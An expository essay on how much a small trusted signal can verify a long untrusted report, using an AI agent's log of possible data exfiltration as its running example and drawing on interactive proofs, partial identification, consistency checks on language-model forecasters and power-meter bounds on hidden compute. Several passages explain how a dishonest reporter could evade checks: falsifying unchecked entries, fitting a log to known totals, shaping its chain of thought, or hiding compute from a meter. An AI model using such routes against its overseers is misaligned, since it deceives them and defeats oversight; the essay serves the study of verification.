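# How much a small trusted observation can constrain a large untrusted report

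## The problem and its terms

The problem of checking a long report against a small trusted observation arises whenever one party knows far more than another and may have reason to lie. Suppose an AI agent has carried out one million operations on a company's computers. It hands over a log that says, for each operation, yes if it sent data outside the company and no if it did not. There are 2^1,000,000 possible logs, and the company cannot investigate a million operations to find the true one. It can pull the raw network records for only twenty operations, which gives it twenty reliable yes/no answers. Or it can read a 20-bit number that a sealed device on the outgoing line computed from all the traffic. Either way, the company learns twenty bits. How much of the log those bits can confirm depends on how the company obtains them and on what the agent knew when it wrote the log.

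### Terms

The agent is the *reporter*, the party that writes the report (the technical literature usually calls it the prover), and its log is the *untrusted report*. The company is the *verifier*, which accepts or rejects the report. The network records or the device's number are the *trusted signal*, which is information about the world that reaches the verifier by a route the reporter cannot alter. The signal is trusted only because of that route, so if the agent can write to the device's memory, the 20-bit number is part of the report. Many different histories of the million operations would have produced the same signal, and together they form its *consistent set*.

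A checking procedure needs two guarantees. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true report with high probability. *Soundness* means that it rejects a false report with high probability, whatever the reporter does. A company could get perfect completeness by accepting every log, or perfect soundness by rejecting every log. Achieving both is hard because soundness must hold even against an agent that has studied the checking procedure and written its log to defeat it.

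A verifier that is right with "high probability" may still err often in a single run, because repeating the test makes errors rarer. *Stream Verification* (Thaler, 2015) uses the conventional thresholds, under which the verifier reaches the right answer with an honest prover at least two thirds of the time and accepts a wrong answer from a dishonest one at most one third of the time. If a test always passes a true log and passes a false one with probability 1/3, a false log passes twenty independent runs about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

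Completeness is harder to guarantee when the entries rest on judgment. If the log recorded whether each of the agent's replies was harmless, an honest agent and an honest auditor would disagree about some of them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies an auditor who checks a model owner's claims about its own model, and it allows the two to score the same output differently. Its protocols need a margin between acceptable and unacceptable claims that is more than twice the average disagreement, because otherwise the auditor cannot distinguish a lie from a difference of opinion.

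Two further terms describe how a procedure can work with little information. A *commitment* is a step that fixes the report before the verifier chooses what to check. The agent might deliver the entire log, or send a short value computed from it that would expose any later change. *Proximity* is a weaker goal than full soundness, because the verifier has to reject only reports that are wrong in more than a stated fraction of places. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) builds proof systems that meet this goal and accept correct inputs, with the verifier reading only a small part of the input. At a threshold of one percent, a log of a million entries may pass with up to 10,000 of them false.

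### Where the question comes from

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989, first submitted in 1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how the notion of a proof changes if the verifier may toss coins and question the prover. Their verifier has limited computing time, while their prover has no limit. They pointed out that the verifier only needs to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses, and doesn't need to trust the prover's program or even know it.

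Program checking developed alongside this work. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote the original definition by the computer scientist Manuel Blum. A checker receives a program, one input and a confidence level k. If the program is right on every input, the checker must declare its answer correct with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, and if the answer on this input is wrong, it must report a bug with at least that probability. Running a second, correct program would satisfy the definition, so a useful checker must also be much faster than solving the problem. To check a program meant to compute powers modulo m, Kompella and Adleman use the identity a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). The checker picks f at random, runs the program to get all three powers, then multiplies the first two itself and compares the result with the third. This catches a wrong a^b if the program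 is right on most other exponents, which the checker has to establish beforehand with similar tests.

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) concluded in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that one small reliable computer could monitor many supercomputers running untested software, and only the small one would have to be trustworthy. In their survey *State of the Art Report*, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) use a borrowed example to illustrate the results that followed in 1992. A million diners receive an enormous bill, and there is always a way to rewrite it so that a few queries are enough to check the total.

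The rewritten dinner bill lets a reader check the sum, but not whether anybody ordered the lobster. When a verifier delegates a computation, it already has the program and the input, which determine the right answer. The agent's log is different because whether operation 417,203 sent data outside the company is a fact about the world, and even a thorough check of the log's internal consistency would not establish it. Naor and Rothblum describe the same problem in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking* for files on an unreliable server, where an adversary who can rewrite everything can substitute a well-formed copy of a different file. To detect a false but consistent report, the verifier needs some information from outside it.

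AI researchers took up these tools under the name *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems that know or do more than the supervisor can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier. Its example is a model that learns to write long legal contracts. Training would cost far too much if a person had to read a complete contract to produce each label, so the protocol must use human judgments sparingly. The best-known approach of this kind, from 2018, adds a second AI that argues against the first. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and lists more than twenty ways present oversight methods could degrade. The institute finds that those methods largely work on today's systems but depend on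 features that may not last.

### Bandwidth and access

*Bandwidth* is the number of bits that a channel delivers to the verifier. *Access* is how much of the world the trusted instrument observes, however few bits it passes on. In the example, the company gets twenty bits either way, but the sealed device observed a million operations and the twenty network records cover 0.002 percent of them.

The kind of observation greatly affects what the company can conclude. Suppose the agent has already handed over its log. In a *spot check*, the company then picks twenty operations at random and compares each entry with the network record. If k of the million entries are false, all twenty checks miss them with probability of about (1 − k/1,000,000)^20. Alternatively, the device could compute a *fingerprint*, a short value that depends on the whole record, using random choices that the agent never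 saw. The company computes the log's fingerprint in the same way and compares the two. With a suitable method, any given false log matches by luck with probability of only about 1 in 2^20, or roughly one in a million.

| False entries in the log | Chance that 20 random spot checks find one | Chance that a 20-bit secret fingerprint exposes the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.9999% |
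| 100,000 | 88% | 99.9999% |

Spot checks have some advantages over fingerprints. A failed check identifies a particular false entry, whereas a mismatched fingerprint shows only that the log differs somewhere from what the device recorded. The fingerprinting device also has to be in place before the operations happen, and it has to record them perfectly, because one accidental misreading in a million would make a true log fail. Full access is not enough without secrecy. If the device only counted the yes entries, the agent could change one yes to a no and one no to a yes, and the count would still match.

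A verifier with very little memory can make up for it by seeing all the data. Thaler's survey concerns a verifier that sees every item of a long data stream once and can store almost none of it. Such a verifier cannot answer even basic questions exactly on its own, but it often can with an untrusted helper. For example, to find the median of a million numbers, the helper, which must know the numbers beforehand, announces the median at the start. The verifier then needs only two 20-bit counters to count the numbers below and above that value, and it rejects the answer if either count exceeds half the total.

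Naor and Rothblum study a user who stores a file of n bits on an unreliable server, keeps a secret fingerprint of s bits, and later reads q bits of the stored copy to test whether the file can still be recovered. They prove that if the adversary has unlimited computing power, s × q must be at least proportional to n. For a million-bit file, ignoring the constant, a user with a 1,000-bit fingerprint must read about 1,000 bits at each check, and a user with a 100-bit fingerprint must read about 10,000. They also show that a user can do much better only if the adversary's computing power is limited and one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

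Access can require effort both to collect a case, such as a real conversation with a chatbot, and to evaluate it, which may take an expert's time. Couteau and colleagues count the two separately. A procedure that reduces only the evaluation effort is still useful when experts are the main expense.

The phrase "low-bandwidth oversight" has a different meaning in writing on *iterated amplification*, a proposal for training AI in which an overseer answers hard questions by dividing them among many assistants. There it means deliberately limiting what the overseer reads in order to protect the overseer, whereas the company with the log has a narrow channel that limits what it can find out. Paul Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotage. More copies of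 the same overseer would not help, since the argument would work on all of them. Christiano proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to carry an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10^8 possible queries (about 27 bits per query) to contain no attack, but unsafe with 10^30 (about 100 bits), partly because people could actually test something like 10^8 queries. The overseer loses some abilities as a result. For example, nobody translating a French sentence would see the whole sentence, so the translation would suffer.

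### Four questions about any mechanism

A checking mechanism's guarantees depend largely on whether the reporter can alter the signal, whether it knows in advance what the verifier will check, whether it must commit to its report before the check, and whether the verifier must catch every falsehood or only large ones.

*Tampering* means altering the signal or whatever the instrument observes, and no later calculation can repair it. This matters for AI oversight. UK AISI lists a model's internal activations, its actions, its messages to other AI systems and its chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a task) among the things overseers now examine. Because the model itself writes the chain of thought, an overseer who treats it as a trusted signal is assuming that the model does not shape it for the reader. That assumption is about the reporter's behavior rather than the route.

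A spot check fails if the agent knows in advance what will be checked. An agent that knows which twenty operations the company will examine can report those truthfully and invent the other 999,980. UK AISI describes a milder form of this problem, in which models increasingly recognize that they are being tested and adjust their behavior. However, the verifier's choices don't always have to stay secret once they are made. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a variant of their system, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover sees each of the verifier's coin tosses as it happens, but not before. Later work showed that every statement provable with secret coin tosses is also provable with visible ones, although the protocol may have to change.

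Unpredictable checks achieve little if the report can change in response to them. If the agent never delivered its log and only answered questions about single entries, it could answer each one truthfully, pass every comparison with the network records, and still make a false claim about the total. Babai and colleagues noticed the same danger in a program that computes its answers on demand, since it can adapt each answer to the questions so far. They run a separate replica of the program, ask it one randomly chosen question, and reject if its answer differs from the original's. Chen and colleagues have the prover send checksums at the start, because otherwise it could choose among several slightly different records during the questioning.

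Whether small falsehoods matter depends on what the company wants to conclude. A checker that reads very little will not notice slight changes, so Babai and colleagues require the input to be in an error-correcting code, a format in which any two valid versions differ in many places. Nobody can put past events into such a format. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. They consider this natural for human judgments, which contain errors anyway. The assumption is reasonable for a claim such as "fewer than five percent of the operations sent data out", as long as the true figure is not close to five percent, but not for the claim that none did, because one false entry out of a million could conceal the only theft.

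## What a fixed, known observation can rule out

An agent that knows exactly what the company will observe can write any log that fits the observation, and the company can reject only logs that do not fit. What the company can conclude depends on how many false logs would fit and whether those logs differ on the point at issue.

### The counting bound

If the world is a list of n yes/no facts, there are 2^n possible worlds. A fixed signal of b bits assigns each world one of at most 2^b values. The consistent set of a value contains every world that would produce it, so each world belongs to exactly one consistent set. At most 2^b sets therefore divide the 2^n worlds among them, and their average size is at least 2^n / 2^b, or 2^(n−b). The largest set is at least as large as the average, so it contains at least 2^(n−b) worlds. For a log of a million yes/no entries and a 20-bit signal, that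 is at least 2^999,980 worlds.

Small consistent sets can exist, but few worlds belong to them. At most 2^b consistent sets have fewer than 2^(n−b−k) worlds, so together these sets contain fewer than 2^(n−k) worlds. With k = 10, fewer than one possible log in a thousand belongs to a consistent set smaller than 2^999,970. The company may do better if it considers some logs much more likely than others, since it can choose a signal that separates the likely logs from the rest.

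If two worlds, W1 and W2, produce the same signal, no way of reading the report lets the company accept a true report of W2 but reject a false one. When W2 is the real world, an honest agent reports W2, and completeness requires the company to accept. When W1 is the real world, a dishonest agent can also report W2. The company then has the same signal and the same report, so it accepts with the same probability. Tossing coins at this stage helps only if the coins lead to a new observation of the world.

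The bound shows that false logs matching the signal exist, but the agent still has to find one. If the signal is a count of the yes entries, the agent can easily do this by swapping a yes with a no. If the signal is a 20-bit value from a publicly known scrambling function, the agent can try altered logs until one matches, which takes about a million attempts. For some cryptographic functions with 256-bit outputs, nobody knows a feasible way to find a match. A known signal from such a function can prevent an agent with limited computing power from finding a matching false log, even though an enormous number of logs match it.

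### What a trusted total settles

Suppose the sealed device on the outgoing line counts how many of the million operations sent data out. The count can take 1,000,001 values, which fit into 20 bits. If the count is 500,000, the log must have exactly 500,000 yes entries among its million positions. About 2^1,000,000 / 1,253 logs meet that condition, or roughly 2^999,990, so the count removes only about ten bits of the agent's freedom to choose a log. If the count is zero, the only consistent log is the one with no yes entries, so the same 20-bit reading fixes every entry.

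| Trusted total of yes entries | Bits of the log that remain open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | about 11,400 |
| 100,000 | about 469,000 |
| 500,000 | about 999,990 |

The number of open bits matters less if the company wants to check one claim. A signal settles a claim when the claim is true in every world of the consistent set, or false in every one. A total of 500,000 settles the claim that half the operations sent data out. It also settles some claims about parts of the log, such as that at least 100,000 of the first 600,000 operations sent data out, because the remaining 400,000 can account for at most 400,000 of the total. The total does not settle whether operation 417,203 sent data out, since the consistent set contains logs with either answer.

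If the company instead reads twenty network records, chosen in a way the agent knows, every possible outcome leaves exactly 999,980 bits open. The company knows those twenty entries for certain, but the total could still be almost anywhere between zero and a million. A company that cares about the overall volume of leaks should therefore use the counter, and one that cares about twenty particular operations should read the records for those operations.

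### Ranges instead of answers

A trusted signal often limits a claim to a range of possible values without establishing the exact one. Suppose trusted counts show that 70 percent of operations ran at night and 60 percent opened customer files, and the agent reports what share did both. Only 30 percent ran by day, so even if all of those opened customer files, another 30 percent must have opened them at night. The share that did both is therefore at least 30 percent, and it can be at most 60 percent, the share that opened customer files. In general, if a share a of the entries has one property and a share b has another, the share with both lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

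Both ends of the range are possible, so the two counts alone cannot narrow it. If the properties were statistically independent, the overlap would be 42 percent, but the counts do not show that they are. The company can reject a reported overlap of 25 percent but has no grounds to reject 35 percent or 55 percent. The lower limit also falls quickly as more properties are added. If ten properties each hold for 90 percent of the entries, there may be no entry that has all ten.

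Economists call this *partial identification*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies the term when data and assumptions rule out some conceivable values of a quantity but leave more than one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the remaining values as all those that could generate the same observable data. They form a consistent set for one quantity rather than for the whole world. Manski traces the overlap bounds to the logician George Boole in 1854 and the probability theorist Maurice Fréchet in 1951, and dates the systematic study of such ranges in economics to the 1990s.

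His basic case is missing data. Suppose the company has trusted records of 800,000 operations, of which 80,000 sent data out, and no records of the other 200,000. The true total lies between 80,000, if none of the unrecorded operations sent data out, and 280,000, if all of them did. That is 8 to 28 percent of the million operations, a range as wide as the share that left no record. Collecting more operations with the same proportion of gaps would reduce sampling error but would not narrow this range. This is an identification problem, which remains even with unlimited data of the same kind.

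Researchers often avoid the range by assuming that the gaps in the records are random. The unrecorded operations would then resemble the recorded ones, and the company would estimate that 10 percent of all operations sent data out. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. It is even less credible if the agent knows which operations leave records, because the agent can then choose to send data only through those that don't. Some statisticians have found worst-case figures too wide to be useful, including William Cochran, who downplayed his own earlier proposal of this kind for that reason in 1977. But the full range matters when the reporter may lie, because he can choose whichever point in it suits him.

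Several loose signals can be informative together. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three doctors give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1 for the probability that patients survive. If the true probability is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest but contributes nothing, because the other two imply it. A verifier choosing a second instrument should therefore ask which worlds it would exclude that the first does not. If the three ranges had no value in common, a verifier could tell that at least one of the assumptions behind them was false without observing the true probability.

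### Rules that tie entries together

The counting bound assumed that all 2^n worlds were possible. If the company knows a rule that the real entries must obey, it can start with far fewer. Suppose that the agent's outgoing connection starts closed and, once open, cannot be closed again, so that every entry after the first yes must also be yes. Only 1,000,001 logs obey this rule. A trusted total of 500,000 now identifies a single log, whereas without the rule it left about 2^999,990 possible logs. If the company instead learns from one trusted entry that operation 400,000 sent data out, it knows that the 600,000 operations after it did too.

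The company has to trust the rule as much as it trusts the signal. If the agent has found a way to close the connection, the deduction fails, and the company may reject a true log. Physical laws are more dependable, and they let a power meter constrain a data center's report of its work.

Rules can also expose errors when the verifier has no trusted observation. If sixteen people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a whole number of sixteenths. A reader who has seen none of the ratings can therefore reject a reported average of 7.10, since the nearest possible averages round to 7.06 and 7.13.

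*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out how far such reasoning can go for a test with no answer key. A classifier labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". Three numbers describe its performance: how many items really are "a", how many of those it labeled correctly, and how many of the "b" items it labeled correctly. Before anyone sees its answers, 286 combinations of these numbers are possible. Afterwards 35 remain, because the number of correct "a" answers can take five values (zero to four) and the number of correct "b" answers can take seven (zero to six). These 35 combinations still range from all answers wrong to all answers right.

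A second classifier helps only if it disagrees with the first, because then at least one of them must have made a mistake. If they agree on every item, any score remains possible. Corrada-Emmanuel applied this method to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers that a benchmark's creators and GPT-4 had each graded as a win for one side or a tie. No possible answer key would let both graders exceed about 46 percent accuracy on every label. Human expert judgments showed that GPT-4's accuracy on ties was about 14 percent, so comparing the grades alone had revealed a problem but greatly understated it. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares the method to an error-correcting code that can detect only some errors.

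### Consistency checks without ground truth

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a general test for AI models whose answers people cannot verify. The tester chooses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the true answers. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving that stage. If the forecaster's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which. A wholly true set of answers always passes, so the test has perfect completeness, but it does not have perfect soundness because false answers can satisfy Q too.

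The researchers first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human and scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet Leela's score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that give the worst results. For large discrepancies, it found up to nine times as many failures as random testing. A system with a low failure rate on random questions can therefore still have weaknesses that a determined tester would find.

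They also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models of the time, counting a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from zero to one. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to one, but GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of pairs. On a harder check, which compared conditional probabilities using Bayes' rule, GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8 percent of cases. In 78 of 1,560 cases in a separate experiment on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

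When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. A reporter that knows the checks in advance may likewise learn to pass them without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

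Different checks produce different kinds of error, so a tester who wants an overall score needs a common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses money, measuring the inconsistency of a set of forecasts as the largest profit a trader can guarantee by betting against them. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same election. For 60 cents each, a trader can sell the forecaster two bets, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, which guarantees a profit of at least 20 cents.

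If the forecaster never changed its prices, the trader could repeat the bet without limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market that adjusts its prices as the trader bets. Moving the probability of an event from p to p′ earns the trader log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The trader chooses new probabilities that make the worst possible outcome as profitable as possible. For an event with stated probability p and its opposite with stated probability q, the guaranteed profit is

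−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p and q sum to one, the expression in brackets equals one and the profit is zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057. The measure penalizes errors more heavily near certainty, where a small difference in probability can mean a large difference in odds.

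The researchers used ten checks, including the overlap bounds, which require the probability that two events both happen to lie between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the overlap check in 24 percent of cases and the check on opposites in 58 percent. The more consistent forecasters in the study also tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. Overall inconsistency had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on opposites alone, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall relationship to better models being both more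 consistent and more accurate.

Newer models still state probabilities that contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. It used Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it agrees with some probability distribution, exactly when no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. The test considered all combinations of bets on the events at once, with a total stake of at most one dollar, and found the largest guaranteed profit. This profit, in dollars, equals the smallest δ such that changing each stated probability by no more than δ can make the whole set coherent.

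In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a unit of each range and sells a third of a unit of the combined range makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each model about fourteen such events for 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Irrelevant remarks, including a note that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, made GPT-OSS-120B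 less coherent.

Its incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked all fourteen questions in one query. This is discouraging for a company checking an agent's log, because the agent writes the log as one document and can reconcile the entries before handing it over. Consistency checks are more likely to catch a reporter that answers related questions separately, without remembering its earlier answers.

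Correcting inconsistencies directly can also make forecasts consistent without making them much more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the news. Moving its probabilities to a nearby consistent set removed every violation measured but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Asking a language model, without special training, to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0 percent worse. The paper's own method trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the probabilities. It left some violations but improved the score by 9.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent when the reasoning was withheld. Most of the gain therefore came from evidence about the events that the probabilities alone did not contain.

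Training a model to forecast better does not remove every kind of inconsistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced a small model's guaranteed-profit violations by 15 percent overall, but its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent with each other.

### Coherent lies

No internal check with perfect completeness can detect a false report if the world it describes obeys all the known rules and produces the trusted signal. Such a report could be true as far as the verifier knows, and perfect completeness means accepting every report that could be true. More rules exclude more false worlds, but the verifier cannot distinguish among those that remain.

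If the agent opened the connection that cannot be closed at operation 200,000 but reports opening it at operation 600,000, the log is still consistent with the rule. A trusted total would expose the lie, and so would a trusted record of operation 400,000, which would show a yes where the log has a no. But if the agent knows beforehand that the company will read that record, it can report operation 400,000 as the opening instead. The log then agrees with the record while the agent still conceals 200,000 transfers, so the record limits the size of the lie without preventing it.

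Forecasts have the same weakness. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50 percent to every question passes several of their checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. A check on conditional probabilities would catch this strategy, because a 50 percent chance of one event and a 50 percent chance of a second given the first imply a 25 percent chance of both, not 50 percent. It would not catch the stock forecaster, whose probabilities are all consistent with one another.

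The problem also affects methods that look for truth inside a language model without labeled examples. One such method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Truth has this property, but so do other features. For instance, if a character in the prompt agrees with a statement, the character disagrees with its negation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this and related methods on data with such competing features. One dataset contained political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

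*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends the use of coherence in training against this objection. A language model has already learned a great deal from its training data, and most coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, conflict with that knowledge, so searching for coherent answers should favor true ones. The argument is reasonable for a model trying to improve its own answers, but it implies that coherence needs outside information. It is much weaker when the model is the reporter, because a dishonest reporter itself holds the knowledge that would contradict its lie, and it needs only one of the coherent falsehoods that remain.

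A more practical defense relies on the difficulty of lying consistently. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect dishonest answers if it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may hold for a witness under questioning, but much less for a reporter that has time to prepare and knows which figures it must match. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three language models summary statistics on twelve variables for hip-fracture patients and had each model write records for 1,000 imaginary patients. The records differed from the statistics by an average of 0.164 standard deviations for one model and only 0.027 for another. The researchers wanted artificial data for preliminary medical research, but a dishonest reporter could use the same procedure to fit a long report to a few known totals.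 The researchers also tested the records against correlations they had not given the models. A verifier can similarly keep some of what it knows secret, so that the reporter has to match figures it cannot foresee.

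## Physical measurements set against detailed declarations

A reporter with time to prepare can make a long account agree with every total it knows. But it cannot run a computation without using energy, or answer a message before light could have delivered it. A verifier with a trusted instrument can use such physical limits to reject some declarations without seeing the activity they describe. How many declarations the verifier can reject depends on what else could have produced the same reading.

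### Power draw and declared computation

Some proposed AI rules would apply only above a set amount of computation. A US executive order, for example, temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company can evade such a rule by declaring a small workload and running a larger one. An inspector could check the declaration with a power meter on the data center's supply line, where the readings would not pass through the company's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a company could still hide.

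Over any period, the energy a chip uses is

energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead,

where the overhead includes idle power and cooling. The meter has access to every operation, because each one uses energy, but it delivers only their combined cost. If the energy per operation and the overhead were fixed, the inspector could work out the number of operations. But the company controls both. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and the voltage. Multiplying zeros, for instance, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers.

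Suppose 1,000 joules remain after subtracting the overhead. The chip performed 500 trillion operations if each used two picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and twice as many if each used one. Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect meter, so a more accurate one would not separate these cases. As in other cases of partial identification, the reading leaves a range of possible totals.

A company can exploit this range by running its declared work with as little energy as possible and using the energy saved for hidden work. The inspector has to accept any total that an honest run could have produced, including one with energy-intensive operations and high overhead. The company can therefore save up to the difference between the most and least energy the declared work could use, plus the same difference for overhead. Dividing this energy by the least energy a hidden operation could use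 gives the largest number of hidden operations that the inspector cannot rule out from the reading.

It is convenient to express the result as a fraction of what the chip could do in the whole period if it ran only in the declared number format. Let h be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. The energy limit on hidden work is then s·h + b, where

- s is the range of the declared cost per operation, divided by the lowest cost of a hidden operation;
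- b is the range of the overhead power, divided by the power the chip would need to run hidden operations at the lowest cost and at its full declared-format speed.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves at most a share 1 − h of the period free, and the company may fill it with operations in a format that runs γ times as fast. Both limits apply, so the bound is

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ].

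As declared work increases, the energy limit on undeclared work loosens and the time limit tightens. If b is smaller than γ, the worst case for the inspector occurs where the two limits are equal, at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ). The bound is then γ(s + b)/(s + γ).

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center AI chip. Declared work in a 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, mostly depending on the values being multiplied. The idle power ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. After allowing for measurement error, the researchers used an overhead band 41.2 watts wide. The cheapest hidden work was 8-bit multiplication of zeros, at a minimum of 0.51 picojoules. The chip's published top speeds are 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit format, so γ is 2.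 This gives

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

largest β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16, at h = 0.42.

At that point the declared work runs at an average of 131 trillion operations per second. Making this work less energy-intensive saves 143 watts, and low overhead saves another 41. The savings can power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, which just fit into the free 58 percent of the chip's time. The company would be hiding more operations than the chip could perform if it ran only in the declared format.

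Kimpson and colleagues also showed that at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity can be hidden in practice. The 1.16 figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work can all occur together. It also uses the published speeds; at the speeds the researchers reached, it would be 0.91. However, the researchers could not control the chip's clock on their system. A company that can slow the clock, and lower the voltage with it, might have a wider range of energy use than they measured.

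The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran and that it ran in the declared number format, neither of which a power meter can establish. If the company invented the work, all the energy set aside for it would be available for something else. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules across all the formats tested, so without a check on the format, the meter reading would constrain very little.

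An inspector who knows or assumes more can lower the bound considerably. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | What changes in the formula | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the format of the declared work | – | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from rerunning it on trusted hardware | Range of declared cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
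| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI workloads tested | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | Overhead band falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Inspectors cannot yet lower the bound from about 1 to 0.34 by rerunning the work, because they have no way to observe the clock speed the company used. Rerunning the work shows how much energy it takes at the inspector's clock speed, but the company may have used another speed, at which the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. The chip could report its own clock speed securely, the facility could lock the clocks, or an external sensor could detect the speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but none of these methods is ready for use. The figures of 0.071 and 0.059 also depend on observing the clock speed.

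Even with the clock visible, the bound is 0.34 only if the inspector's hardware and the company's differ by just 0.05 picojoules per operation. Chips of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, but the researchers did not compare different models. A difference of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound to about 0.54.

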